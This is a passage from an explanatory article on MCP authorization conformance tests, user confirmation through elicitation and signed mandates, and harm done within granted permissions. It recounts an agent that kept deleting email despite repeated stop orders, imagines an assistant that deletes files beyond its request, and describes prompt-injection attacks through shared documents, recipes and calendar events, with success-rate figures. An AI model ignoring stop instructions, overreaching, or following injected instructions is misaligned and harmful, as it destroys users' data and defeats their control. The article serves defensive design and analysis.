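The second and third rows show the two permitted kinds of exclusion. A framework gap is a requirement that the other party could observe but that the suite can't yet test. The file should link to an open issue for it. A requirement that is not protocol-observable needs only a reason, since nobody expects a test. This kind includes rules about what appears on the user's screen, and would include a rule that the assistant must ask the user before deleting a file.

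The second row matters because the client's comparison in the first row needs an `iss` value. The official suite, as documented, tests clients and MCP servers, and uses an authorization server only to support those tests. Even if it did test authorization servers, it would report a breach of this requirement as a warning rather than a failure, because the requirement is a SHOULD.

This treatment fits the definition of SHOULD, but it means that people who want authorization to be pass-or-fail have to write tests and also persuade the maintainers to change the important SHOULDs to MUSTs.

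The proposal's sponsor, the maintainer who guides it through review, checks that the file is complete and decides which sentences count as requirements. The sponsor is an odd choice for this role, since they presumably want the proposal to pass. The maintainers considered giving the decision to the people who run the test suite, but did not want to give a veto to a group that nobody had elected to approve changes to the specification. They rely instead on public scrutiny, since anyone can see in the file that a proposal has, say, ten MUSTs and eight exclusions, and ask why.

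Model Context Protocol's *new-sep*, a set of instructions for an AI coding assistant, helps sponsors and authors by having the assistant collect the sentences that contain the fixed, capitalized words and propose a check for each. This should catch most omissions, although it could miss a requirement written without the capitals.

If a test conflicts with the specification, the specification prevails and the test counts as a bug. An implementer who thinks a test is wrong can dispute it by citing the relevant part of the specification. Once a maintainer of the suite labels the test as disputed, it doesn't affect anyone's grade until the two sides settle the dispute. If they can't, either side may take it to the core maintainers. A pass-or-fail requirement needs a process like this because a mistaken test could otherwise force every developer to copy the mistake.

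SEP-2484 does not apply to proposals that became final before it took effect, which exempts much of the authorization flow. For example, MCP servers have had to check token audiences since June 2025, so the new rule does not require anyone to write the test described above. Volunteers may add it, and the maintainers say they welcome such contributions.

### Who gets the grade

The maintainers grade software kits in three tiers, and Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* gives the current terms. A Tier 1 kit must pass 100% of the required tests, a Tier 2 kit must pass 80%, and Tier 3 has no minimum. The deadline for fixing a critical bug is seven days in Tier 1 and two weeks in Tier 2. Critical bugs include serious security vulnerabilities, so these deadlines may matter as much as the score to somebody choosing a kit.

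Tier 1 requires more than a perfect score. Kits must also have full documentation and support new features before each revision of the specification comes out. The four kits in Tier 1 in July met the feature deadline, according to the Model Context Protocol release announcement. The official Ruby kit already had a 100% pass rate when it reached version 1.0, but the Model Context Protocol blog placed it in Tier 2 at that point. It was promoted on 30 October 2026, according to Releasebot's *Model Context Protocol Release Notes* (2026).

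Only Tier 1 comes close to a pass-or-fail rule. The PHP audit scored 50 client scenarios, 39 of them about authorization. Under Tier 2's 80% mark, a kit could fail ten of the 50, and nothing in the tier requirements stops all ten from being authorization scenarios. A Tier 2 kit could therefore lack the issuer check and several others. The Model Context Protocol proposal for the tiers shows that an early version of the scheme suggested kits display badges such as "90% MCP Compliant". A developer could not tell from that badge whether the missing 10% concerned progress messages or stolen tokens.

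The 100% pass rate leaves out tests that are pending, skipped or disputed, as well as tests for experimental features. No tier requires a kit to support extensions such as Enterprise-Managed Authorization, so a company that relies on this one can't infer from a kit's Tier 1 status that the extension works.

Each official kit's developers run the suite themselves and publish the results. To be promoted, a kit must reach the required score in its latest stable release, and a working group of maintainers decides. The group may demote a Tier 1 kit if even one test on that release fails continuously for four weeks. Since the suite is public, anyone who doubts a score can repeat the run. This is better than a vendor's unsupported claim, though it isn't an outside inspection.

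The larger gap is between the kit and what people build with it. The maintainers do not grade the file service, the assistant or the agent inside it. Developers can switch off the audience check in a Tier 1 kit, or keep using a two-year-old version. Under SEP-2484, anyone may run the suite on a finished product and report the result, but no one has to.

Some projects run the server tests voluntarily. One independent project did so in August 2026 and recorded the exact version of the suite, with a hash so that others could confirm they had the same copy. *Conformance evidence* calls this record "reproducible evidence, not certification". A vendor could attach the same kind of record to every release of a file service. At present, anyone who wants deployed servers to pass has to ask each operator individually.

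### Products tested against each other

The OpenID Foundation's scheme does test finished products. *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event* (2026) sets out the test plan. Vendors have been testing their products with one another since the summer. The Foundation's working group plans to publish the results just before a session at the identity and access management (IAM) summit, which the research and advisory firm Gartner is holding from 7 to 9 December. No results were out by late November.

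The organizers want to show how companies can let only authorized agents reach their systems, and how agents can use another organization's server without making the user sign in again. Participants can test client ID metadata documents, the basic MCP flow from first refusal to access, and Enterprise-Managed Authorization. They may enter a client, an MCP server, a gateway, an identity provider or an authorization server. The event is a useful complement to the official suite because the suite uses a mock authorization server.

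If a client and an authorization server work together, each vendor fills in a table about the other's product and leaves the column for its own role empty. The vendor ticks a feature if the other product "successfully implements and enforces" it, leaves the box blank if the other product claims to support it but the test fails, and writes "unable to test" if either product doesn't support it at all. The working group accepts the tables only if they don't contradict each other.

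Some of these boxes represent real security checks. One row covers whether an authorization server issues tokens only to clients the company has approved. For Enterprise-Managed Authorization, the participants check the issuer, audience and type of the client's signed identity statement, and the authorization server also verifies the signature and the client ID. A statement meant for a different authorization server should fail.

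The test for the basic flow is less demanding. An MCP server has to refuse a request without a token, publish a well-formed metadata document and respond to a request with a token. None of those steps involves an expired token or one issued for another service. The server receives credit in the final results if a partner has ticked the row for the metadata document. So the event may well show that two vendors' products can connect without showing whether either would reject the dishonest recipe service.

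The bar for success is also low. A participant needs only one tick in its final table, and a feature gets a tick there if a single partner ticked it. In an invented example in the plan, a login method fails between two products but is still ticked in the published table because it worked between the authorization server and other clients. The working group says it will also publish how many partners each participant tested with, which should help careful readers interpret the table.

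A low bar makes sense for a free first event meant to get competitors into the same tests, but it would make little sense as a condition for access to people's files. Anyone using the results to decide on such access should look at which boxes a product has checked, and probably ask for a second round in which each participant tries to get in with an invalid token.

The Foundation says that FAPI, its OAuth security profile for financial services, has become the standard of choice for open banking, in which customers let outside programs use their bank accounts. An agent that pays invoices poses similar risks. FAPI's adoption suggests that an industry can agree on stricter rules than OAuth alone provides, although banks had supervisors to push them.

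### Whether anyone requires a pass

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, has taken up agent authorization but has not required a test. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper for a possible project. The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

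The project has moved slowly since. The centre has published a summary of the comments, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". (SI stands for Super Intelligence, the term the centre now uses there for AI.) The centre wants to use the comments to decide the project's scope and whether to build a demonstration. It describes the eventual product as practical guidelines. NIST guidelines can influence companies and government offices, but they wouldn't by themselves keep a failing server off the market.

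Fisher and Galluzzo, of NIST's staff, agree with much of the case for the flow. They argue in *Back to the Future* that developers should build on existing identity standards and stop repeating old mistakes, such as giving an agent the user's own password or a key that never expires. They want each agent to have its own identity, linked to the person or organization that runs it. They also note that developers can already use tokens with narrow permissions and a fixed audience. A server that passed the audience check above would meet one of these aims.

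They are less optimistic about what happens after a company adopts such standards, writing that moving to a modern authorization system "doesn't automatically solve the problem" of overly broad access. They mention Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that lets a client describe the permission it wants in more detail than a scope allows. A file service could use it to offer permission to delete files in one folder instead of the whole account. A conformance test can check whether the service enforces the permission it granted, but someone still has to decide how broad that permission should be.

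It is unclear whether any other regulator or any large buyer requires a pass. A buyer could write that requirement into a contract without waiting for NIST. The contract would need to name the product and version, the version of the test suite, and the authorization checks that must pass without exception. For an MCP server, it would also need to require the foreign-token test, because a server may pass the official suite without taking it.

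## The case for building user confirmation into the protocol

None of the authorization tests described so far could have protected the signed contract, because the user had granted `files:write` before the assistant looked for duplicates. At that point, nobody could have known that the assistant would mistake the contract for a duplicate.

When the agent calls the deletion tool, the call names the file, and the file service can look up when somebody last opened it, how many people share it and whether a backup exists. A confirmation prompt at this point can show the user all of this, while the consent page could only describe a class of actions in advance. So the decision should wait until the specific action is known. The argument is strongest for actions that are consequential and hard to undo, such as deleting files, sending mail or paying invoices. It is weak for listing files, where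 asking each time would mostly annoy people.

Narrower scopes solve only part of this problem. A service could hardly offer permission to delete only duplicates, because the model identifies the duplicates later, by comparing files. The model got that comparison wrong with the contract.

Supporters of confirmation also argue that the check should run in host or server code rather than depend on the model. A model told to ask the user before deleting anything will usually do so, but a check in code runs on every call, even when the model doesn't follow the instruction. If the protocol defines how a server requests confirmation, a file service can ask the user through any assistant that supports the feature.

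### An inbox and a lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked OpenClaw, an AI agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting mail anyway. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced her posts about the incident and a screenshot of the conversation on his blog.

In the screenshot, Yue asks the agent at 6:00 PM what it is doing. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she tells it to stop, the last time in capitals, but it keeps running commands. One step, which the agent had labelled a "nuclear option", would trash everything in the inbox from before 15 February that wasn't on its list of mail to keep. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer.

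Yue wrote that the same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent's software shortens the earlier conversation to fit within the amount of text the model can read at once. The shortened version left out her instruction to wait.

Yue was Director of Alignment at Meta and lost hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She called it a "rookie mistake". If someone whose job is AI alignment can make it, people with less experience probably will too.

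This is one incident, and the explanation is Yue's own. But it illustrates the weakness of a confirmation rule that exists only as text in the conversation, since anything that removes the text also removes the rule. The compaction would not have removed a check outside the model.

The agent in the screenshot was running terminal commands, so no MCP server was in a position to ask her for confirmation. OpenClaw or the mail service would have had to ask. Building confirmation into MCP therefore protects only what agents reach through it.

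### What the specification requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification has a lot of language about consent, but hardly any of it is binding. The strongest sentences are on the front page, quoted here from the July release candidate. The rules on the tools page are weaker but use the specification's defined keywords.

| Rule | Where it stands | Keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Users explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations | Front page | "must", in lower case |
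| Hosts obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool | Front page | "must", in lower case |
| Implementers build robust consent and authorization flows | Front page | SHOULD |
| A human can always deny a tool call | Tools page | SHOULD |
| Applications present confirmation prompts for operations | Tools page | SHOULD |
| Clients ask for confirmation of sensitive operations | Tools page | SHOULD |
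| Clients show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server | Tools page | SHOULD |

Keywords such as "must" are binding in the specification only when written in capitals. The sentence on consent uses a lowercase "must", so a host that calls a tool without asking the user violates no binding requirement. According to the specification, the protocol itself also can't enforce its principles on consent.

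The first rule in the table would be impossible to enforce even with its keyword in capitals, because it requires users to *understand* every operation. Of the two rules on prompts, one covers operations in general and the other covers only sensitive ones, without defining "sensitive". Developers have to decide which operations are sensitive, and they may know nothing about a tool except the information its server provides.

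### Hints about which tools are dangerous

Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach annotations to its tools, which are short descriptions of how each tool behaves. Besides a display title, there are four of them, each true or false:

| Hint | What "true" means | Value assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, and don't only add | true |
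| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people, systems or content | true |

The file service would mark its listing tool as read-only, so a host could list files without asking the user. If the developers forgot to annotate the deletion tool, the host should treat it as destructive by default. These defaults are sensible. But nearly a year after introducing annotations, the Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote that many servers ship without them, and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

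A dishonest server can mark its deletion tool as read-only and delete the files anyway, so clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by calling all annotations hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

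Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, the documentation of the official TypeScript kit, advises clients never to base decisions about using tools on an untrusted server's annotations. Hosmer's position is close to this advice, which may be a little too strict. Falsely labeling a tool destructive gives the user an unnecessary prompt, while falsely labeling it read-only removes a prompt she needed. A cautious host could therefore accept any annotation that adds a prompt and ignore any that removes one.

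Even accurate hints are coarse, because they describe a tool, not a particular call. A deletion tool has the same annotation whether it removes a spare copy or the only signed contract. The maintainers add that a tool's risk depends on what else is in the session, so a tool that searches email can't be classed as safe or dangerous on its own.

Hosts also make little use of annotations. When the maintainers surveyed the field, no MCP client showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest thing in production was a read-only mode on GitHub's server, which about 17% of users had switched on. The maintainers think companies want more annotations, while developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do.

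### "Delete 3 files?"

The file service can prompt the user itself, which MCP calls elicitation, so it doesn't have to rely on the host to act on a hint. Under the July 2026 revision, a server may do this only while processing a request from the client, so every prompt relates to something the user or her agent started.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers illustrated the new method in their release-candidate post with a server that asks "Delete 3 files?". They changed some field names before the final release. In the final format, which Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out, the exchange would run roughly as follows. First, the agent calls a tool to delete files `a`, `b` and `c`. The file service doesn't delete them yet, and replies:

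```
"resultType": "input_required",
"inputRequests": {
  "confirm": {
    "method": "elicitation/create",
    "params": {
      "mode": "form",
      "message": "Delete 3 files?",
      "requestedSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": { "ok": { "type": "boolean" } },
        "required": ["ok"]
      }
    }
  }
},
"requestState": "(a string that only the server needs to understand)"
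```

The host shows the user a form with the message and a yes-or-no field. It must make clear which server is asking and let her decline or cancel. If she agrees, the client sends the original call again with a new request number, her answer and the server's string:

```
"method": "tools/call",
"params": {
  "name": "delete_files",
  "arguments": { "files": ["a", "b", "c"] },
  "inputResponses": {
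    "confirm": { "action": "accept", "content": { "ok": true } }
  },
  "requestState": "(the same string)"
}
```

The file service now has what it needs and deletes the files. It didn't have to store the first call, so a different one of its machines could handle the second.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines three values for the `action` field. "Accept" means that the user explicitly approved and submitted the form, "decline" means that she explicitly refused, and "cancel" means that she dismissed the question without choosing, for example by pressing Escape.

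A user who sets the field to "no" and presses "Submit" has still accepted the form, so her reply contains `"action": "accept"` together with `"ok": false`. A server that checks only the action would delete her files after she refused. The documentation for the official Model Context Protocol Python SDK includes a folder-deletion example that handles this reply as a separate case. Servers may also set a default value for each field, and clients that support defaults SHOULD fill it in. If the default for `ok` is true, a user who presses "Submit" without checking the field has agreed to the deletion.

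The Python example also prevents the model from supplying the confirmation. The tool's inputs include the folder's path but no `confirm` field. If `confirm` were an ordinary input, the model could set it to true itself, which would bring back Yue's problem.

### What the user sees and what the string contains

In the maintainers' original example, the string in `requestState` is ordinary text in a common encoding. Anyone can decode it:

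```
{"step":1,"files":["a","b","c"]}
```

The file names are in the string, which the client must not read, while the message for the user contains only the number three. A user who sees "Delete 3 files?" can't tell whether the contract is among them unless the host also shows the tool's inputs. The file service could easily list the names in the message and note that one of the documents is signed. The protocol requires the message to be readable and to explain why the server is asking, but nobody can test whether it gives the user enough information.

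The string also passes through the client, which could change it. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* says a server MUST treat the returned string as if an attacker controlled it. If the contents affect what the server does, the server MUST protect them against changes, for instance by attaching a code computed with a secret key, and reject any string that fails the check. A server built from the post's example would break this rule if it deleted whatever files the string listed without checking the string.

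Servers SHOULD also include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the original request in the protected string. The digest lets the file service detect when the second call names `d` but the user was asked about `a`, `b` and `c`. These fields don't stop a client from reusing an approval before it expires. Reuse does little harm with a deletion but could pay an invoice twice, so a server that needs an approval to work only once MUST enforce single use itself.

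A short expiry works poorly for agents that run while their users sleep. If the agent calls the deletion tool at three in the morning, the approval string may expire before the user wakes up. The file service can request approval again on the next attempt, but the task has to wait for the user whether or not the string expires.

### When the client has no way to ask

Support for elicitation is optional, and clients declare with each request whether they support it. A server MUST NOT send a question to a client that doesn't. The server's developers must then decide how to handle the deletion, and projects have made different choices.

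Couchbase, a database company, lets operators of its MCP server list the tools that need confirmation. The list is empty by default. According to Couchbase's *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls* (2026), a listed tool runs without confirmation if the client doesn't support elicitation. Whether users see a prompt before using a listed deletion tool therefore depends on their client, though the operator might reasonably believe that everyone sees one.

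By contrast, django-stateless-mcp is a library for building MCP servers, and a recipe in its documentation page *elicitation forms and confirmations* follows the rule "no confirmation means no delete". This is the safer default for irreversible actions, but it makes the tool useless to anyone whose assistant can't show the confirmation request.

Couchbase also warns that its confirmation setting applies to named tools, not to kinds of action. If the operator requires confirmation for the tool that deletes a document, the agent can still delete documents without confirmation through the tool that runs database queries. The agent needn't be malicious to do this. It may just try another tool after the user declines the first prompt. A sound confirmation rule therefore has to cover every way of producing the same effect, which is harder for developers to get right than a list of tool names.

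### What a test can see

A test can check much of this exchange because the question and the answer are both messages. But MCP doesn't require a server to ask before it deletes anything, so the protocol needs a new rule to test against. The rule might be that a server MUST receive an accepted, affirmative answer before it carries out a destructive call.

To test the file service against this rule, the tester acts as the client. She calls the deletion tool on `a`, `b` and `c`, and checks that the service returns a question and that all three files still exist. Then she sends a reply and lists the files again. She uses fresh copies of the files each time she repeats the test.

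| Tester's reply | Result needed for a pass |
|---|---|
| Accept, with `ok: true` | The server deletes `a`, `b` and `c` and nothing else |
| Accept, with `ok: false` | No deletion |
| Decline or cancel | No deletion |
| No reply at all | No deletion |
| Accept, with `d` in place of `c` in the repeated call | No deletion; the server refuses or asks again |
| Accept, with another user's approval string | No deletion |

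In another run, the tester declares that her client can't show questions. The service should then send no questions and delete nothing. Couchbase's server would fail this run.

These verdicts are about as exact as the one for a token with the wrong audience. The tester can confirm that the server asked, received an answer and waited for that answer before deleting anything. Two of the rows depend on binding an approval to a user and a request, which is only a SHOULD today, so the new rule would have to require that too.

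A confirmation requirement in the protocol would also take a while to arrive. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires every proposal to be final and merged two and a half months before a release, which means mid-January for the March 2027 revision. Nobody has written this proposal yet, and it would need a test before becoming final, so the September release is more plausible.

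The tester can't tell who answered, because an acceptance that the user gave after reading the file names is identical to one that the host generated in a few milliseconds. Under the general rules for these exchanges, the client gathers what the server wants "from the user or other sources". That phrase makes sense for other kinds of request, since a server can also ask for output from a language model. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, points out that a server can request a user's confirmation and a model's output together and receive both in the same reply. The server has to rely on the client to identify which of the two came from a person.

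A tester who controls the host can do somewhat better. She can connect the assistant to a mock server, have the server ask its question, and leave the keyboard alone. If an acceptance arrives, the host answered by itself. This test seems well worth doing, since it would catch an assistant that approves everything by default. It wouldn't show how the assistant behaves after a user ticks "always allow", or when a company has configured it for its own staff. And when a person does answer, the tester can't tell from the message whether they read the question. Experiments have examined the separate question of how well people decide when an agent asks them.

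### Asking on the server's own page

The file service can display the question on its own web page instead of relying on the host to display it. In elicitation's URL mode, the server sends a web address instead of a form. The host must show the user which site the link leads to and get her consent before opening it. She then answers on that page, and her answer never passes through the client.

The maintainers designed this mode for passwords, payments and similar secrets, which a server MUST NOT request through a form. The file service could also use it for deletions, by having her sign in on its own page and checking that she is the user whose agent made the call. In this mode, "accept" means only that she agreed to open the link. The service learns from its page whether she approved the deletion, so a host that accepts without asking her can't approve it on her behalf.

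This is a real improvement because a careless or dishonest host can no longer forge the answer with one line of code. But an agent that can operate a browser where the user is already signed in may be able to open the page and press the button itself. The service could require a fingerprint or security key at that point, which the agent can't supply. Each extra step makes the assistant more tedious to use, though, and few people will use a security key forty times during a routine task such as organizing their documents.

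### Signed permission for one action

Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension that Fisher and Galluzzo mention, can put one particular action into the permission itself. Torsten Lodderstedt, Justin Richer and Brian Campbell published the standard in 2023 as RFC 9396. A client sends the authorization server a structured description of what it wants to do, in a field called `authorization_details`. One of the standard's own examples is a payment of 123.50 euros to "Merchant A". For the three files, a service might define this:

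```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "file_deletion",
  "locations": ["files.example"],
  "actions": ["delete"],
  "files": ["a", "b", "c"]
}]
```

The authorization server must reject an unknown type or a description that doesn't match its type's definition. When it asks for consent, it must show the user what the client is requesting. If the user approves, the server attaches the approved details to the access token, and the file service checks each call against them.

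The user doesn't sign anything in this process. If the token uses a signed format, the authorization server signs it. Otherwise the file service has to query the authorization server for the token's permissions. The client can also sign its request, so that nobody can alter the details while they pass through the browser.

The file service can verify from a signed token that a particular authorization server approved deleting `a`, `b` and `c`, for this client and until a certain time. A call to delete `d` with the same token would fail, whatever the model or the host did in the meantime. A tester could check this the same way as the audience rule, with one matching and one non-matching request.

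The signature doesn't prove that the user read the list, or even saw one. The authorization server may have approved the request under a company policy without asking her, and the resulting token can look the same as one she approved. The signature also can't show that the three files were duplicates. If the model picked the wrong file before it composed the request, the signed token contains that mistake.

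There are also practical obstacles. MCP's step-up procedure works with scopes, so the client and the file service would have to make their own arrangement for finer permissions. RFC 9396 leaves each service to define its own authorization types, so a general-purpose assistant would have no standard way to ask an unfamiliar file service for permission to delete three files. A shared definition for common actions such as deleting, sending and paying would fix this, if somebody wrote one and enough services adopted it.

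### Signed purchases

Payment protocols have gone further in building in user confirmation, because a bank or a merchant may later need to show who agreed to what. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 other companies. Its central idea is the mandate, a signed record of what a user authorized an agent to buy, and the first version has three kinds.

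A cart mandate covers a purchase that the user approves on the spot. The agent and the merchant put together a cart with the items, price and delivery details, and the merchant signs it to commit to the offer. The user then sees the cart on a screen that the agent doesn't control, such as her phone's own payment page, and confirms with a fingerprint or passcode. Her device signs the purchase with a key stored in protected hardware.

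A payment mandate goes to the card network and the bank. It links the payment to the cart and records that an agent was involved and whether the user was present, so the network and the bank can judge the risk.

With these records, a verifier can check that the merchant offered this cart at this price, that a key belonging to the user approved it, and that nobody changed the offer or the approval afterwards. This is much stronger evidence than a message containing `"action": "accept"`, which any program can write. A host would need the user's device and her fingerprint to answer for her.

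A valid mandate doesn't prove that the user read the cart. She may have confirmed out of habit, someone else in the house may know her passcode, or a compromised phone may have displayed one cart and signed another. The mandate also doesn't show whether the agent chose well. If a misleading product page led the agent to pick an overpriced seller, both signatures on the purchase would still be genuine.

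An intent mandate is for purchases an agent makes while the user is away. The user signs a plain-language description of what she wants and can add limits, such as permitted merchants, particular products, a requirement that purchases be refundable, and an expiry date. A program can check that the merchant is on her list and that the mandate hasn't expired, but it can't check as reliably whether a pair of shoes is what she meant by "comfortable shoes for a wedding". That takes judgment, and the agent has already used its own to choose the shoes.

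With an intent mandate, the user is again giving permission before anyone knows what the agent will do. The mandate is narrower than a scope such as `files:write`, and its expiry date and list of merchants limit the damage the agent can do. But the argument for confirmation calls for a decision at the moment of action, which the mandate does not provide.

Signatures also change who bears the loss. If the user's device had signed the list of forty files she approved, the contract would still have been lost, but the assistant's maker could have used the signed record to argue that she had decided to delete it.

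## The case that harm happens inside granted permissions

Conformance tests and signed approvals both deal with whether somebody gave permission. Some people who work on agent security expect little from them, because they think agents will do most of their damage with permission that a user really gave, in general terms, before anyone knew how the agent would use it. Their logic is hard to dispute, but the evidence on how often such damage happens is patchy.

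### Two deletions, one set of checks

Suppose the user keeps 10,000 files with the file service, three of which are spare copies. She has granted `files:write` and asks the assistant to delete the duplicates. In run A, the assistant deletes the three spare copies. In run B, it deletes three tax records that exist nowhere else.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The assistant | The assistant |
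| Token | Genuine and current | Genuine and current |
| Audience | `files.example` | `files.example` |
| Scope | `files:write` | `files:write` |
| Result of the check | Allowed | Allowed |
| What the user loses | Nothing | Three tax records |

The check and the damage depend on different things:

```
allowed = f(client, token, audience, scope)
harm    = g(arguments, context, what the user wanted)
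```

All the inputs to `allowed` are the same in both runs, so the result must be the same. The file service must either permit both deletions or refuse both, and if it refuses both, the assistant can't do the job. A better test suite doesn't help, because a pass only shows that the service computes `allowed` correctly, which it did in run B.

If a permission were limited to one folder or a list of files, the check would cover some of the arguments and the problem would be smaller. But run B was wrong because the user wanted to keep her tax records, and in MCP her request stays with the host.

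Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) similarly write in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* that OAuth and TLS, the standard that encrypts web traffic, lack the granularity and context awareness that agents need. They give this as background to their tests of other protocols, so it is an informed opinion rather than a finding.

People can also cause harm within the permissions they have been granted. An accountant with access to every ledger can destroy the wrong one even when the access controls work as intended. Companies accept that risk partly because they choose their accountants, who work at human speed and don't usually follow instructions that strangers have slipped into the ledgers. An agent can finish deleting records in seconds, and it might follow such instructions.

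### Three ways to lose the tax records

The file service's log of run B could look the same whether the cause was an attack, overreach or a mistake.

A stranger might share with the user a document containing a line that tells any AI reader to delete the tax folder. The assistant opens the document to compare it with her other files, and the model treats the line as an instruction. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. NIST uses the terms "agent hijacking" and "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that reach the agent through material such as emails, websites and code repositories.

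An assistant can overreach even when no one is attacking it. It might delete the three duplicates, notice that the tax records are nine years old, and delete those too because the user seems to want a tidy account. It has identified every file correctly but done more than she asked.

The model might also get the comparison wrong. Tax returns from consecutive years share a layout, a name and much of their text, so a careless comparison could class them as copies. The signed contract in the earlier example was lost this way.

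Developers need to know what caused the harm because the remedies differ. A defence against injection has to withstand attackers who will write a new document when one fails. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes when comparing files, but it won't necessarily overreach less. Developers want agents that keep working without constant supervision, and that persistence can also lead an agent to continue after the task is done.

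### The confused deputy

Prompt injection is a form of the confused deputy problem, which also affects MCP servers that act as go-betweens. The name comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy, which described a company that let its customers use a compiler. The compiler could write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. One customer asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the name of the billing file as the destination. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

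The compiler used the company's authority to carry out a customer's instruction. In the attack on the tax records, the assistant likewise uses the user's authority, in the form of her token, to carry out an instruction from the stranger who wrote the document. The stranger never obtains a token, so PKCE, the issuer check and the audience check don't stop the attack.

The audience rule stops the operator of the dishonest recipe service from using the user's recipe token at the file service. But he can still publish a recipe with a hidden instruction to fetch her tax records. If the model follows it, the assistant sends the file service the correct token and fetches the records for him.

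Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains why this is so hard to prevent. The user's request and the text of a web page enter the model as a single sequence of tokens (small pieces of text, not access tokens), and models can't reliably use the source of an instruction to decide whether to follow it. A compiler can keep its settings separate from its input, but a model has to read the page to do its job, and it is useful because it follows written instructions.

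### Why the risk belongs to the session

The trifecta in Willison's title is a combination of three capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker can influence
- a way to send information out

If an agent can read private data, process untrusted content, and send data outside the system, an attacker can trick it into sending them the private data. The theft fails if the agent lacks any one of these capabilities. The ability to send data out is the hardest to remove, because an agent can do so by loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click.

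A single tool can be enough to expose private data. With a mail tool, anyone can send the user an email, her inbox is private, and the tool can forward messages. Willison imagines a friendly email asking the user's assistant to forward her password-reset messages to an attacker and then delete them. Researchers found the same combination in GitHub's official MCP server. An agent using it could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish what it found in a pull request (a proposed change to a project).

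More often, users assemble the combination themselves. In a demonstration that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers describe, researchers combined a malicious event description in Google Calendar, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. The maintainers say that the attack depends on the code tool, which would be just as dangerous if it were built into the host. MCP makes such combinations easy to assemble, so they treat the risk as a property of the session rather than of any single server.

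A user might have these three services connected:

| Server | Authorization tests | What it adds to the session |
|---|---|---|
| File service | Pass | Private data |
| Recipe service | Pass | Text that strangers can write |
| Mail service | Pass | A way to send data out |

Each server has its own token with the right audience, and no server passes a token to another. The data moves through the model, which reads the recipe, fetches the tax records and writes the email.

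This weakens one advantage of conformance tests, which is that each product can be tested separately. Sixty tests were enough for ten clients and fifty servers because whether one product follows the authorization rules doesn't depend on the others. But a user who connects three of the fifty servers has 19,600 possible combinations, and testing each server separately can't show which of them are dangerous.

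Destroying files is even easier than stealing them, because the attacker doesn't need a way to get data out. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes Tim Kellogg's labelling scheme, which covers both destruction and theft. A tool is red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions, and blue if it can take a critical action that an attacker shouldn't be able to trigger. The agent should avoid mixing red and blue tools. Kellogg used a language model to label about 200 tools.

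Under this scheme, if other people can share documents with the user, the file service is unsafe even before she connects anything else to her assistant. Reading a shared document is red and deleting a file is blue. The scheme identifies the danger but leaves her with an awkward choice, because she needs both actions to clean up her account.

### How often injection succeeds

Developers have made prompt injection much harder against the best models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, recently launched a public tracker of such risks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives its main results, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a figure for Moonshot's Kimi. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from July that also allowed up to 15 attempts. The two sets of results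 may not be strictly comparable.

| Model | Developer | Results from | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Tracker | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Tracker | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Tracker | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | Tracker | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | July | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | July | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | July | 20.0% |
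| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | July | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | July | 43.9% |

An assistant running on Nemotron and one running on Argon can go through the same authorization flow and receive tokens with the same scope. The file service has no standard way to identify which model is choosing the files to delete, although the tracker's success rate is about forty times higher for one model than for the other.

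Even 2.3% is a lot when an attacker targets many users. If the benchmark rate held in practice, an attacker who shared fifteen malicious documents with each of 10,000 users would take over about 230 of their assistants.

Repeated attempts matter too. According to Schneier, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in fifteen would be:

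```
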